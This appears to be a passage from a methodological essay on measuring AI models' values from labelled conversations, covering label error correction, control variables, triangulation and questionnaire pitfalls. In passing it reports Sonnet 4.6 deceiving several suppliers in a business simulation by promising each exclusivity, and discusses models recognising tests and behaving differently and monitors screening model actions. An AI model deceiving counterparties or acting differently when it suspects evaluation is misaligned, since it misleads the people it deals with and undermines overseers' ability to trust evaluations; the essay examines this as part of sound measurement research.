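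Whether 3% matters depends on how many conversations someone has. Under the same assumptions, a user who averaged over 38 conversations with each model would rank the two correctly 95% of the time.

A small difference in averages can also produce a large difference at the extremes. If positions follow a bell curve, about 3.9% of Opus 4.7 conversations would lie more than two standard deviations towards caution, compared with 1.6% for Sonnet 4.6. If answers that far out are mostly lectures and refusals, users would probably notice them. However, these percentages depend heavily on the bell curve, and positions built from yes-or-no labels may not follow one, so it would be better to count the extreme conversations directly.

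### Errors in the labels

Epidemiologists describe the errors of a medical test with two rates, and both apply to a labeller. Sensitivity is the share of answers expressing a value that the labeller marks. Specificity is the share of answers not expressing it that the labeller leaves unmarked. In this invented example, a model expresses a value in 5% of its answers in two languages, and the labeller is slightly less specific in the second:

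| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98% | 96% |
| Correct marks, as a share of all answers | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| False marks, as a share of all answers | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Observed rate | 5.9% | 7.8% |

The value appears to be about a third more common in language B. False marks have such a large effect because 95% of the answers do not express the value, so even a small error rate among them produces many false marks. These make up nearly half of all the marks in language B.

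Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For language A this gives (0.059 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.039 / 0.78 = 5%, and for language B it gives 0.038 / 0.76 = 5%. But the correction needs the right error rates for each language. If a researcher measured specificity only in language A and used 98% for both, the estimate for language B would be 0.058 / 0.78 = 7.4%, and the correction would widen the false gap between the languages from 1.9 points to 2.4.

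The correction is also only as precise as the error rates that go into it. Suppose people read 200 answers in language A that do not express the value and find that the labeller wrongly marked four of them as expressing it. The estimated specificity is 98%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to 99.5%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 1% to 7%, even if the labeller had labelled a million conversations. The problem is worse for rare values. Even if no answer ever expressed "amorality", a labeller that wrongly recorded it in one conversation out of 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01%.

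If the labeller makes errors at the same rates for two models, those errors shrink any real gap between them but don't create a false one. The observed gap in a value's frequency is then the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.8. Random label errors also spread conversations out along an axis, which makes a gap measured in standard deviations look smaller. If the reliability of a conversation's position were 0.8, the gap between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 would rise from 0.38 to 0.38 / √0.8, or about 0.42, without the noise. So Anthropic could have understated the differences between its models, provided the errors are similar for each.

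Specificity is especially important because the labeller makes 339 yes-or-no judgements per conversation, one for each value on the fixed list. With a specificity of 99%, it would make more than three false marks in a typical conversation. In the 2025 study, where the labeller named values freely, it recorded an average of only 4.0 values per conversation. False marks might cancel out when researchers average over an axis, but not if the labeller tends to make the same ones in the same language.

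Huang and colleagues point out that short English keywords may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives. For example, a form of respect towards elders that has its own name in Hindi might be recorded as "politeness" or "warmth", or not recorded at all.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested for this directly with 800 translated conversations, but the test's power depends on how many translations there were in each language. At the error rates in the table, 800 conversations per language would yield about 15 false marks in language A and 30 in language B, just enough to tell the two apart. With 100 per language, the counts would be about two and four, a difference that could easily be chance. A test on axis positions would be more sensitive, since each position combines many labels. But translated text can be easier to label than text originally written in a language, in which case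 the test would miss some of the bias.

### What acceptance by reviewers leaves out

The 2025 study's 98.8% accuracy figure corresponds to 79 of the 80 conversations that reviewers checked, with a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to nearly 100%. A bigger limitation is that checking whether reviewers accept a labeller's output doesn't measure its sensitivity, which is the share of relevant cases it detects.

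Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations express caution, and the labeller marks 300 of those and no others. Reviewers who read only the marked conversations would find every label correct, but the labeller would have missed 40% of the conversations that express caution. To discover this, someone has to read conversations the labeller did not mark and decide, without seeing its output, whether they express caution.

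Huang and colleagues' reviewers gave one verdict on a whole list of values, so they could have caught a glaring omission, but their verdicts don't provide an error rate for any particular value. Eighty conversations were also too few to estimate one for most values. A value present in 5% of answers would appear in about four of the 80 conversations, and if a labeller caught three of those four, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 20% to 99%.

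Errors could also differ between the models. Sonnet 4.6 is both labeller and subject, so it might treat its own habits as the normal way to answer. It could then overlook caution in its own answers but mark the same amount in Opus 4.7's, which would widen the measured gap between them. Sonnet 4.6 might instead be better at recognising caution in phrasing like its own, which would have the opposite effect. Leaving the model's name out of the prompt might not help. Huang and colleagues did not say in their instructions for recording values that the assistant was Claude, but they acknowledge that this is often recognisable.

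If a labelling model from another developer found a gap of 0.35 between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, the original labeller's family connection to those models would matter little. A gap of 0.10 would suggest that much of the published difference depended on which model did the labelling. Anthropic's privacy rules make it hard to send conversations outside the company, but it could run an open-weight model on its own servers.

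### What the controls remove

Anthropic controlled for the values users expressed because people may bring different expectations to different models. If Sonnet 4.6 attracts people who want reassurance, it will give more reassuring answers even if it treats any given user exactly as Opus does. The control lets Anthropic compare how the models respond to users who express the same values.

Controlling for users' values works only as well as the labeller identifies them. In another invented example, 40% of model A's users and 20% of model B's want reassurance. Both models give warm answers to 60% of those users and to 20% of everyone else. Overall, model A is warm in 36% of conversations and model B in 28%, and the 8-point gap comes entirely from the difference in users. Perfect control would remove the gap. But if the labeller identifies only half of the users who want reassurance, the other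 half are grouped with everyone else, and the gap shrinks only to about 5 points. It would not be surprising for a labeller to miss half, since the 2025 study found user values in many more conversations once the labeller also counted strongly implied ones.

The control can also remove real differences between models. One reason is that users sometimes react to what the model has said. Another is that the labeller reads both sides of the conversation together, so a very frank answer may lead it to record "honesty" for the user as well. The control will then treat the model's frankness as something the user asked for.

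A less obvious distortion comes from adjusting for users' later messages, which depend on both the model and the user's temperament. Suppose one model flatters people and another does not. Many ordinary users of the first model will eventually ask for honesty, but only unusually demanding users of the second will. Matching users who "value honesty" would then compare ordinary users with demanding ones, a difference that did not exist before the adjustment. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, and they generally avoid adjusting for anything that happens after the treatment they are studying.

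Some of these problems would make the published gaps too large and others would make them too small, so there is no simple way to tell which way the gaps are off overall. It would help to report the gap with no control for user values, with a control based on the first message only, and with the full control. If the gap stayed near 0.38 in all three, these problems would not matter much. The uncontrolled figure is useful either way because it describes what each model's users encounter.

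### How researchers usually check such labels

Social scientists have also begun using language models as labellers, and their checks are uneven. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers in eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks, nearly all of them text labelling. The review mostly excluded studies of how AI models behave, so its figures describe common practice with language-model labellers, not the quality of studies of AI values.

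Researchers assessed convergent validity in 38 of the 50 tasks, according to the review's chart (its text gives 39), usually by comparing the model's labels with human ones. They reported no validation for eight tasks and only one kind for 28. Hardly any researchers checked discriminant validity, which for a caution label would mean testing whether the labeller also marks answers as cautious when they are merely long or formal.

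The comparisons were often weak. One group of researchers checked 50 posts out of 68,000, a sample that would contain two or three examples of a value found in 5% of posts. For six tasks, researchers did not report how well the human coders agreed. For another six, they compared the language model with an off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts emotional words. They did not check that the tool worked on their material, so its agreement with the model would be poor evidence that either was accurate.

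Definitions were often missing as well. For 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and left the model to interpret it. Desai and colleagues worry that the concept's meaning then depends on the model, whose interpretation cannot be traced to any scholarly tradition or identifiable group of people. The same concern applies to a list of 339 value names, since "responsibility" could cover a warning about debt, an apology for a mistake or a refusal to write malware. However, Desai and colleagues also cite work by Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith, who found that detailed definitions in the prompt sometimes made a model's labels worse.

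They also point out that a labeller sometimes refuses to process a conversation. Some researchers discarded these conversations, and others asked again until they got an answer. These refusals could seriously bias value measurements, because a labeller is most likely to refuse conversations about harmful requests, where values such as "harm prevention" tend to appear.

### Correcting the figures with human labels

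The most direct remedy is to have people label a random subsample without seeing the labeller's output. Desai and colleagues recommend a written codebook, training for the coders, several coders per item and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Correcting for chance matters when values are rare. If two coders each marked 5% of answers at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time, because both would usually leave an answer unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Coders who each marked 5% of answers and agreed on 95% of them overall would have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47, which is only moderate.

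Human labels are not automatically correct either. When Anthropic compared a sentiment labeller with existing labels, a manual review attributed most of the disagreements to differing definitions rather than clear errors. The labeller recorded the emotional tone of the language, while the existing labels recorded the writer's opinion of the subject. Researchers have to resolve such differences before calculating a meaningful sensitivity.

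Once there are trustworthy human labels, researchers can combine them with the machine labels. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the labeller reads everything, people label a random subsample, and the average disagreement in the subsample corrects the overall figure:

corrected rate = labeller's rate in all conversations + average of (human label − machine label) in the subsample

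In language B, the labeller's rate is 7.8%. If people label 1,000 random conversations and find the value in 5.0% of them, while the labeller found it in 7.8% of the same conversations, the correction is −2.8 points. The corrected rate is therefore 5.0%. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, this method doesn't require knowing the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, and it works whatever the pattern of errors.

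Adding machine labels to human ones can improve precision only slightly, or not at all. With 1,000 human labels alone, the standard error would be about 0.69 percentage points. Adding 100,000 machine labels reduces it to 0.54 in language A, which is equivalent to having about 1,600 human labels. In language B, the machine labeller makes so many false marks that the standard error stays at 0.69. Desai and colleagues caution that improvements from such methods tend to be small and that the methods may not help in a particular case. But using the machine rate for language B without correction would give an estimate that was off by 2.8 points, despite a standard error of only 0.08 points.

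Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also introduced in 2023, lets researchers sample some conversations for human labelling at higher rates than others. They might sample one in ten of the conversations that the automated labeller marked as expressing a rare value and one in a thousand of the rest, then weight each human correction by 10 or 1,000 to account for the uneven sampling. This gives them more examples of the value for the same labelling effort. They can also use the corrected labels in further analyses, such as a comparison of models that controls for task.

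Both methods need a sample in which each of the conversations being studied had a known chance of selection. The 80 conversations in the 2025 check do not qualify because users had chosen to submit them as feedback, which people may be more likely to do after an especially good or bad answer. Outside researchers cannot draw a suitable sample themselves. In the pilot of Anthropic's Insights tool, Anthropic gave them aggregated outputs but no raw conversations. One option would be to ask a random sample of users for permission to read a conversation, though those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Another would be to estimate error rates on a public collection such as WildChat and assume that the same rates apply to the conversations being studied.

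### Separating the sources of variation

Using several automated labellers is cheaper than using people, but averaging their labels reduces only the errors they do not share. If the errors of any two labellers correlate at 0.6, averaging three labellers reduces the error variance by 27% compared with using one, and the reduction cannot exceed 40% however many are averaged.

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can be used to decide where extra effort would help most. It takes the random error that classical test theory treats as a single term and splits it by source, such as the rater, the task or the occasion. In a value study, researchers would have several labellers read the same conversations, using several wordings of the labelling prompt, across many tasks and languages, and then estimate how much each of these changes the differences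 between models. A labeller that marks more caution for every model does not distort the comparison, but one that does so only for Opus introduces an interaction between model and labeller, which does distort it.

Anthropic's figures give a variance between models of 0.028 on deference vs. caution. With one labeller, there is no way to tell how much of this would remain with another. Suppose that 0.018 reflects stable differences between the models, 0.007 comes from the interaction between model and labeller, and 0.003 from the interaction between model and prompt wording. The generalisability coefficient is the stable part as a share of the total:

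one labeller, one wording: 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.007 + 0.003) = 0.64

three labellers, three wordings: 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.007/3 + 0.003/3) = 0.84

Ten times as many conversations would leave the first coefficient at 0.64, because sampling error is already close to zero. Adding two labellers and two wordings would improve it far more.

The coefficient also depends on how broad the claim is, so a comparison can be reliable for Claude.ai as a whole but nearly useless to a single customer. Suppose that differences between models vary by task, with a variance of 0.010, and by language, with a variance of 0.004. Averaging over many tasks and 20 languages almost eliminates the effect of this variation. But it has its full effect when someone wants to know which model is more cautious about tax questions in Dutch, and the second coefficient falls from 0.84 to 0.51.

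With only three models, an estimate of the variance between models would be very imprecise. A real study would need perhaps 20 or more, preferably from several developers. Even then, an analysis based on generalisability theory can detect errors only where the labellers disagree. If the language models used as labellers all mistook long answers for cautious ones, they would agree, and the analysis would count the mistake as a real difference between the models being studied. Finding that kind of error requires a method that does not rely on a language model to interpret the conversation.

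## Choosing further methods whose errors differ

A second method helps only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. For example, a labeller might mistake long answers for cautious ones. Counting how often each model asks for confirmation before deleting a file would avoid that error, though it would have other faults.

### How much an average gains

Suppose researchers score several AI models for caution with k methods and average the results. Each method misjudges each model by some amount, and these errors have a variance of s². If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of r across the models, the error variance of the average is:

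s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

This comes from adding up the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances between methods, each equal to rs², and dividing by k². The top line has the same form as the design effect for people who contribute several conversations, and for the same reason: a method that shares errors with another adds less new information. With s² set to 1, the formula gives:

| Number of methods | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
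|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

When the methods' errors correlate at r = 0.5, combining more methods never reduces the error variance below half that of a single method. Two methods with unrelated errors are enough to reduce it to half.

A noisier method can therefore be the better addition. Suppose a researcher already has one labeller with an error variance of 1. Adding an equally good labeller reduces the error variance of the average to 0.90 if the two labellers' errors correlate at 0.8. Adding a method with an error variance of 1.5 but unrelated errors reduces it to (1 + 1.5) / 4, or about 0.63. Methods that tend to err in opposite directions are better still. If two methods each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at −0.5, their average has an error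 variance of 0.25, the same as the average of four equally good methods with unrelated errors.

Researchers can't calculate r directly, because they don't know the true values. They can't infer it from how closely the methods agree either, since methods that share errors agree more closely than methods that don't. Instead, they have to work out what could cause errors in each method and whether the same thing would affect the others.

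### Triangulation in social science

Campbell and Fiske (1959) described validation as typically confirmation by independent measurement procedures in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Webb, Campbell and colleagues (1966) applied this idea to social science as a whole in *Unobtrusive Measures*. They thought the field depended far too much on interviews and questionnaires. Such methods can create attitudes as well as measure them, and they reach only people willing to cooperate, but the book's main objection is that researchers used them alone.

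The book collects alternatives that need no cooperation from the people being studied. A Chicago museum had to replace the floor tiles around its hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years, and this difference in wear indicated the exhibit's popularity. One investigator estimated whisky drinking in an officially dry town by counting empty bottles in ashcans. The count doesn't depend on residents admitting to an interviewer that they drink, but a resident who would lie to an interviewer might also hide the empties. Interviews and bottle counts would then both underestimate drinking for the same reason, even though the methods are very different.

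Webb and colleagues proposed giving more weight to methods with less irrelevant variation and to methods whose biases differ from the others'. They quote a remark that anyone would believe dog tracks in the mud over a hundred witnesses who swore that no dog had passed.

The sociologist Norman Denzin set out four types of triangulation in *The Research Act* (1970). Researchers can vary the data (by time, place or people), the investigators, the theories they use to interpret the results, or the methods. For a study of AI values, this might mean labelling conversations from another month, having a second team repeat the analysis, interpreting the results under a rival theory, or adding a test of what the models do. If the labeller mislabels politeness as caution, only a change of method avoids that error.

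Denzin also distinguished between varying one method and using different methods. The direct questions and the requests for advice in Pourdavood's survey of Claude are variations on one method. Comparing them can show whether the format affects the answers, but a badly chosen item would distort both.

Critics of triangulation, including Uwe Flick, objected that methods resting on different assumptions may not capture the same thing. An interviewer and an observer, for example, may be studying different things, since one hears what people tell a stranger and the other sees what they do. Similarly, a questionnaire records how a model describes its values when asked, while a conversation label records which considerations appear in an answer about something else. If a model describes itself as frank and then flatters a user about a weak business plan, both measurements could be accurate.

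This is a good reason not to average the two into a single score for frankness. It matters less when researchers start from a claim specific enough for several methods to test, such as "given the same risky plan, Opus 4.7 warns the user more often than Sonnet 4.6". Blind human ratings and automated labels both provide evidence about that claim, while a questionnaire about the importance of safety provides hardly any.

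### Rules from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have set rules for triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, require at least two approaches that address the same causal question and whose main sources of bias are unrelated. Researchers must account for differences in when and how long people were exposed to the supposed cause. They must also name the main biases of each approach and, where they can, state in advance which way each bias would shift the result. Ideally, some of the biases would shift it in opposite directions. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* distinguishes planned triangulation studies from reviews of existing evidence because researchers choose complementary approaches beforehand and carry them out together.

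Knowing the direction of each method's error helps even when its size is unknown. If one method tends to exaggerate the gap between two models and another tends to understate it, and they give 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, the true gap is probably between those values, ignoring sampling error. If both methods tended to exaggerate, the true gap could be zero.

The rule about duration matters because approaches that seem to address the same question may measure effects over different periods. Lawlor and colleagues discuss research on blood pressure and heart disease in which genetic studies found the largest benefit from lower pressure, long-term observational studies a smaller one and drug trials the smallest. The known biases could not explain this order, because they should have inflated the observational and trial results. But the genetic studies reflected about 55 years of lower pressure,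 the observational studies 13 and the trials fewer than five. Once researchers allowed for this, the results were broadly consistent.

Studies with different designs can still share a bias. For example, a trial might test whether cholesterol causes heart disease by giving people statins, which lower cholesterol. A genetic study might compare people who inherited different versions of the gene for the enzyme that statins block. If statins also affect the heart in some way unrelated to cholesterol, the gene variants probably do too, and both studies would wrongly attribute that effect to cholesterol. Lawlor and colleagues would not count this pair as triangulation, but would accept a genetic study that used variants affecting cholesterol by another route.

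They also exclude applying several statistical methods to one dataset, because the same measurement errors and missing variables would affect every analysis. By this standard, running a different compression technique on Anthropic's 309,815 labelled conversations would usefully check the compression but would not count as triangulation.

### A worked example: breastfeeding and body weight

Breastfed children tend to have a lower body mass index (BMI), which is weight relative to height. Breastfeeding might cause this, or it might reflect confounding, in which some outside factor such as family income affects both. Lawlor and colleagues compared five approaches:

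| Approach | Bias to expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled observational studies, with up to 355,301 people | Exaggerates any benefit, because most studies did not adjust for the mother's BMI and social position | Lower BMI after breastfeeding, but a smaller difference after adjustment |
| A UK group (4,852 people) against groups from poorer countries (10,912) | If social position explains the UK link, the link should vanish or reverse where better-off mothers do not breastfeed more | A link in the UK but not in the poorer countries |
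| Siblings with different breastfeeding histories (studies of 2,734 and 488 pairs) | Understates any effect, because mothers reported breastfeeding years later | Too imprecise to settle the question |
| A trial promoting breastfeeding to 17,046 mothers in Belarus | Exaggerates any benefit, if the programme also encouraged healthier habits | No effect on BMI at age 6.5 or 11.5 |
| Negative control: mice and pigeons in the home | Any link with breastfeeding is probably due to confounding | Less obesity among breastfed children, but also fewer pigeons and more mice |

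The trial is especially persuasive because its result goes against its expected bias. The programme might also have led mothers to feed their children better later on, in which case the trial should have shown a benefit even if breastfeeding did nothing. It showed none. The sibling studies would have been less convincing than the trial even with more families, because faulty memories could hide a real effect.

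Another weakness of the trial is that it compared mothers by whether they were in the programme, and some mothers outside it also breastfed, which would dilute any effect. Lawlor and colleagues note that the programme markedly changed how mothers fed their babies. Dilution could therefore hide a small effect, but it would have to be severe to hide a large one.

The negative control is pigeons in the house, an outcome that breastfeeding cannot plausibly prevent but that has similar confounders to obesity. Breastfeeding was as strongly linked to pigeons as to obesity, which suggests that differences between families could account for both links.

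Someone who still believed in a large effect would need separate explanations for the missing link in poorer countries, the trial's null result and the pigeons. Lawlor and colleagues conclude that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on later BMI. They do not average the five results, because averaging assumes that every approach gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity. The formula for correlated errors shows why shared faults are harmful, but it is not a procedure for combining methods like these.

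### Error sources in measures of AI values

The same rules can guide the choice of methods for comparing AI models. The table applies them to the claim that Opus 4.7 is more cautious than Sonnet 4.6. The directions of bias it lists are informed guesses, and a researcher should write down such guesses before collecting data.

| Method | Main source of error | Likely effect on the measured gap | Shares this error with |
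|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation labels | The labeller mistakes length or tone for a value | Too wide, if Opus 4.7 writes longer answers | Human ratings; any test that a language model grades |
| Questionnaires | Question wording; the model repeats a self-description learned in training | Too narrow, if both models learned similar self-descriptions | Set choices, which also depend on wording |
| Set choices between values | Artificial dilemmas with forced options | Too wide, if a slight preference decides every choice | Questionnaires, if they also force a choice |
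| Observed actions | The model recognises a test and behaves differently | Too narrow, if both models become careful | Set choices and questionnaires |
| Internal signals | The examples researchers used to find the signal | Same direction as the method that supplied the examples | The method that supplied the examples |
| Human ratings | Tone, and what raters have heard about the model | Too wide, if raters know which model they are reading | Conversation labels |

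Internal signals are patterns in the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. To find a signal for caution, researchers typically collect cautious and incautious answers and train a simple program to distinguish them using these numbers. If a language model chose the example answers, that model's mistakes may affect the signal, even though the method doesn't use the final text.

Conversation labels and observed actions work well together because they are probably biased in opposite directions. If Opus 4.7 checked before risky actions more often than Sonnet 4.6 even when both suspected a test, the length of its chat answers could not explain the difference. Human ratings can catch a labeller's obvious mistakes, but they complement the labels less well because both methods rely on the same text, and any difference between the people who use each model would affect both.

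Some overlaps are less obvious. In one study, Anthropic tested twelve leading models on scenarios that forced a choice between pairs of values. It drew those values from the same list of 3,307 that underlies its conversation labels, so both methods would miss any value not on the list. Tests of a model's actions can also overlap with the labels if they rely on a language model to interpret the actions. According to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6, its published safety report on the model, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 screened about 10% of the model's actions in a coding tool during internal use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to analyse the actions it flagged. Counting deletions with an ordinary program would avoid this overlap.

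Researchers could also use negative controls, such as adding harmless background detail, but no warnings, to a set of answers and running the labeller again. If the caution scores rose, the labels would partly be measuring length, and the size of the rise would roughly indicate how much to distrust the caution gap between a long-winded model and a terse one.

### Do matching impressions support the value axes?

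Anthropic's argument from matching impressions rests on comments from users, descriptions by staff and its own launch announcement for Sonnet 4.6. These amount to human ratings, though informal ones. Compared with the published positions, they match less neatly than the argument suggests:

| Impression | Published position | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 is warm | Furthest towards warmth, at 0.17 | Yes |
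| Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models | Furthest towards caution, at 0.24 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 is known for rigour | About 0.07 towards rigour, against 0.10 for Opus 4.6 | Roughly |
| Opus 4.7 shows more transparency, honesty and humility | Leans towards candour | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 shows more brevity | 0.08 towards brevity, against 0.14 for Sonnet 4.6 | Only compared with Opus 4.7 |

Three of the five impressions match clearly. If each were a blind guess about which of three models sits furthest towards one end of an axis, at least three would be right about 21% of the time. The impressions are not blind guesses, and staff may have been comparing only the two Opus models when they mentioned brevity. But the matching is flexible. For example, hedging could count as caution or as candour, since Anthropic describes the candour end as foregrounding the model's own uncertainty. With looser descriptions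 and more axes, some matches are bound to turn up by chance.

The match makes it unlikely that the labeller confused warmth with rigour, or that the axes have nothing to do with what readers notice. In either case, Sonnet 4.6 would probably not have come out as the warmest model. So the match supports the names of the axes and, more weakly, the order of the models. It provides little evidence about whether the gap between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on caution is 0.38 or half that, because people's impressions are not that precise.

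The impressions also add less if they share errors with the labels. The Decoder notes that the results largely match profiles Anthropic had described, and concludes that the agreement is not an independent check. That is mostly right, but the impressions come from different sources, and some are more independent than others.

Users' comments come from people outside Anthropic who weren't labellers. But users were reading the same kind of conversation as the labeller, so a wordy disclaimer could strike both as caution whether or not it warned of a real risk. Some users had presumably also read the launch announcements or other people's complaints. If the errors in users' impressions and in the labels correlated at 0.8, averaging the two would reduce the error variance by only 10%, even if the impressions were as accurate as the labels. Some staff may also know what character the developers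 were aiming for and look for it in the answers.

The launch description is more independent of the conversation data. In Anthropic's announcement, its safety researchers called Sonnet 4.6 "broadly warm, honest, prosocial, and at times funny". According to the system card, this description came from an assessment that included tens of thousands of transcripts from targeted tests, expert reading of hundreds of transcripts and feedback from pilot use. These conversations took place before release, so the mix of Claude.ai users in May 2026 could not have affected the result. However, if a Claude model scored the warmth of the test transcripts, it may have made the same mistakes as the later labeller.

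The description also didn't compare the three models in the study. The system card reports that Sonnet 4.6 was warmer than Sonnet 4.5 and similar in character to Opus 4.6, with some traits stronger. On the warmth vs. rigour axis, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 fall on opposite sides of the average. The two results are compatible because the gap is only 0.27 standard deviations, but the word "warm" in the announcement did not predict the gap.

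A model that seems honest in one setting may be dishonest in another. The Decoder reports that in a business simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, Sonnet 4.6 promised several suppliers at once that each was its exclusive supplier. The model could still be honest in most chats.

Anthropic's argument would be stronger if it started with predictions from people who had seen neither the axis positions nor the launch announcements. They would compare two unnamed models' answers to the same request and choose the warmer or more cautious one. Some pairs should set a short answer with a serious warning against a long one full of empty caveats. If raters chose the short answer as more cautious and the labeller chose the long one, the comparison would reveal an error that users' general impressions could easily have hidden. Anthropic proposes another useful test: changing a model's training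 or standing instructions and checking whether its position on the axes moves as expected. Researchers would then know which way the result should go without relying on anyone's impression of the model.

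## Asking models about their values

Questionnaires are the easiest check on conversation labels. Anyone with access to a model can give it one, without needing private conversations or a labeller. Questionnaire errors also have different causes from a labeller's. However, they are large, and most of the evidence on them comes from personality tests rather than value scales.

### How a model answers a questionnaire

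A researcher sends the model the same instructions that people get, along with one or more items and a set of numbered answers, and asks it to reply with only a number. A program reads the replies and averages the answers to items meant to measure the same thing.

Take an invented item for caution, "I check the details carefully before I act", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Suppose a model has a 40% probability of answering 3, 45% of answering 4 and 15% of answering 5. Each of the following choices could change its score:

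| What the researcher does | What might happen | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the most probable answer | The model answers 4 | 4 |
| Averages over the answer probabilities | 0.40 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 | 3.75 |
| Reverses the numbering, so that 5 means "strongly disagree" | The model still answers 4, which now means "disagree" | 2 |
| Offers six answers, none of them neutral | The model answers 4, "slightly agree" | 3.4 after rescaling |
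| Rewords the item as "I avoid the risk of acting on unchecked details" | The word "risk" draws a stronger answer | 5 |
| Adds "Answer as a 25-year-old who enjoys skydiving" | The model plays the part | 2 |

The first two rows differ because of how the researcher reads the answer. At a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model always pick its most probable word, this model answers 4 every time. At higher temperatures its answers vary, and their average approaches 3.75 as the researcher repeats the question. After 20 repeats the standard error would be about 0.16. Reading the probabilities directly gives 3.75 without repeating the question. It also distinguishes a model that answers 4 at temperature zero but nearly answered 3 from one that answers 4 but nearly answered 5. Repeating the question does not reduce the effects in the other rows.

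Persona prompts can greatly change a model's questionnaire scores. In *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer a 40-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire as someone aged 20 to 39 and as someone aged 80 or over. On the six-point scale, the two personas' scores differed by an average of 1.3 points across ten values, compared with 0.5 between real Europeans of those ages. For stimulation, the gap was 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 among people.

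### Evidence that the answers are stable

Models answer questionnaires with some consistency. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that a model's profile stays recognisable when researchers repeat the questionnaire, though less so when they also change the language. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports relatively stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than symptoms of mental illness, but does not compare these profiles with the models' behaviour.

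How consistently a model answers depends on what the researcher varies. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality and counted how many answers stayed the same after a small change to the prompt. The models were acceptably consistent when the researchers reworded the items or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. They were much less consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, a change that has little or no effect on people.

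A harder test is whether a model's answers fit together as people's do. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a version of Schwartz's questionnaire with three items for each of 19 values. They ran it 300 times with each of five prompts, at two temperatures. For each set of runs, they calculated how strongly every pair of values correlated, then drew a map that placed strongly correlated values close together. In data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, the values on this map form a rough circle.

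Rozen and colleagues then lined up each model's map with the human one and added up the squared distances between matching values, so 0 would be a perfect match:

| Prompt | Distance from the human map, across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Basic: the questionnaire's instructions alone | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Names: answer as a person with a given title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic: answer as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
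| Generated persona: answer as a character the model has invented | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor: answer as a person who holds one named value | 0.10 to 0.23 |

Models therefore reproduced the human pattern reliably only with the value anchor, which tells a model to answer as, for example, someone who believes in obeying all rules and laws. The one exception was Gemma 2 27B, which did slightly better with the demographic prompt (0.15) than with the anchor (0.17), where lower is better.

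The anchor works because a model told to hold one value also gives high scores to that value's neighbours on the circle and low scores to its opposites. Rozen and colleagues found that scores rose and fell smoothly around the circle in every model but one. So these models have learned how human values go together and can apply this when playing a role. That is useful for simulating survey respondents, but it doesn't show that a model has a coherent set of values when it hasn't been told what to value.

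The poor match with the basic prompt is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Schwartz's circle describes how people differ from one another, whereas 300 runs of one prompt are more like one person answering 300 times. The answers were too similar between runs to reveal much about how the values correlate. A more serious problem is that, with this prompt, the models answered inconsistently on items meant to measure the same value. GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first of the 19 values and caring for family and friends 18th, while people on average rank obeying rules 16th and caring for family and friends first.

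### Response habits that look like traits

Stable answers can come from response habits unrelated to the items' content, such as acquiescence and social desirability. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with an item whatever its content. Social desirability is the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good.

Reverse-worded items expose acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. A cautious respondent should agree that "I check the details carefully before I act" and disagree that "I often act before I have checked the details". A respondent who agrees with both is probably acquiescing. In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reported that models often affirmed both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

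With enough items of both kinds, researchers can separate the trait from the habit. If F is a respondent's average answer to the normally worded items, R is the average answer to the reversed ones and 3 is the middle of the scale, then:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

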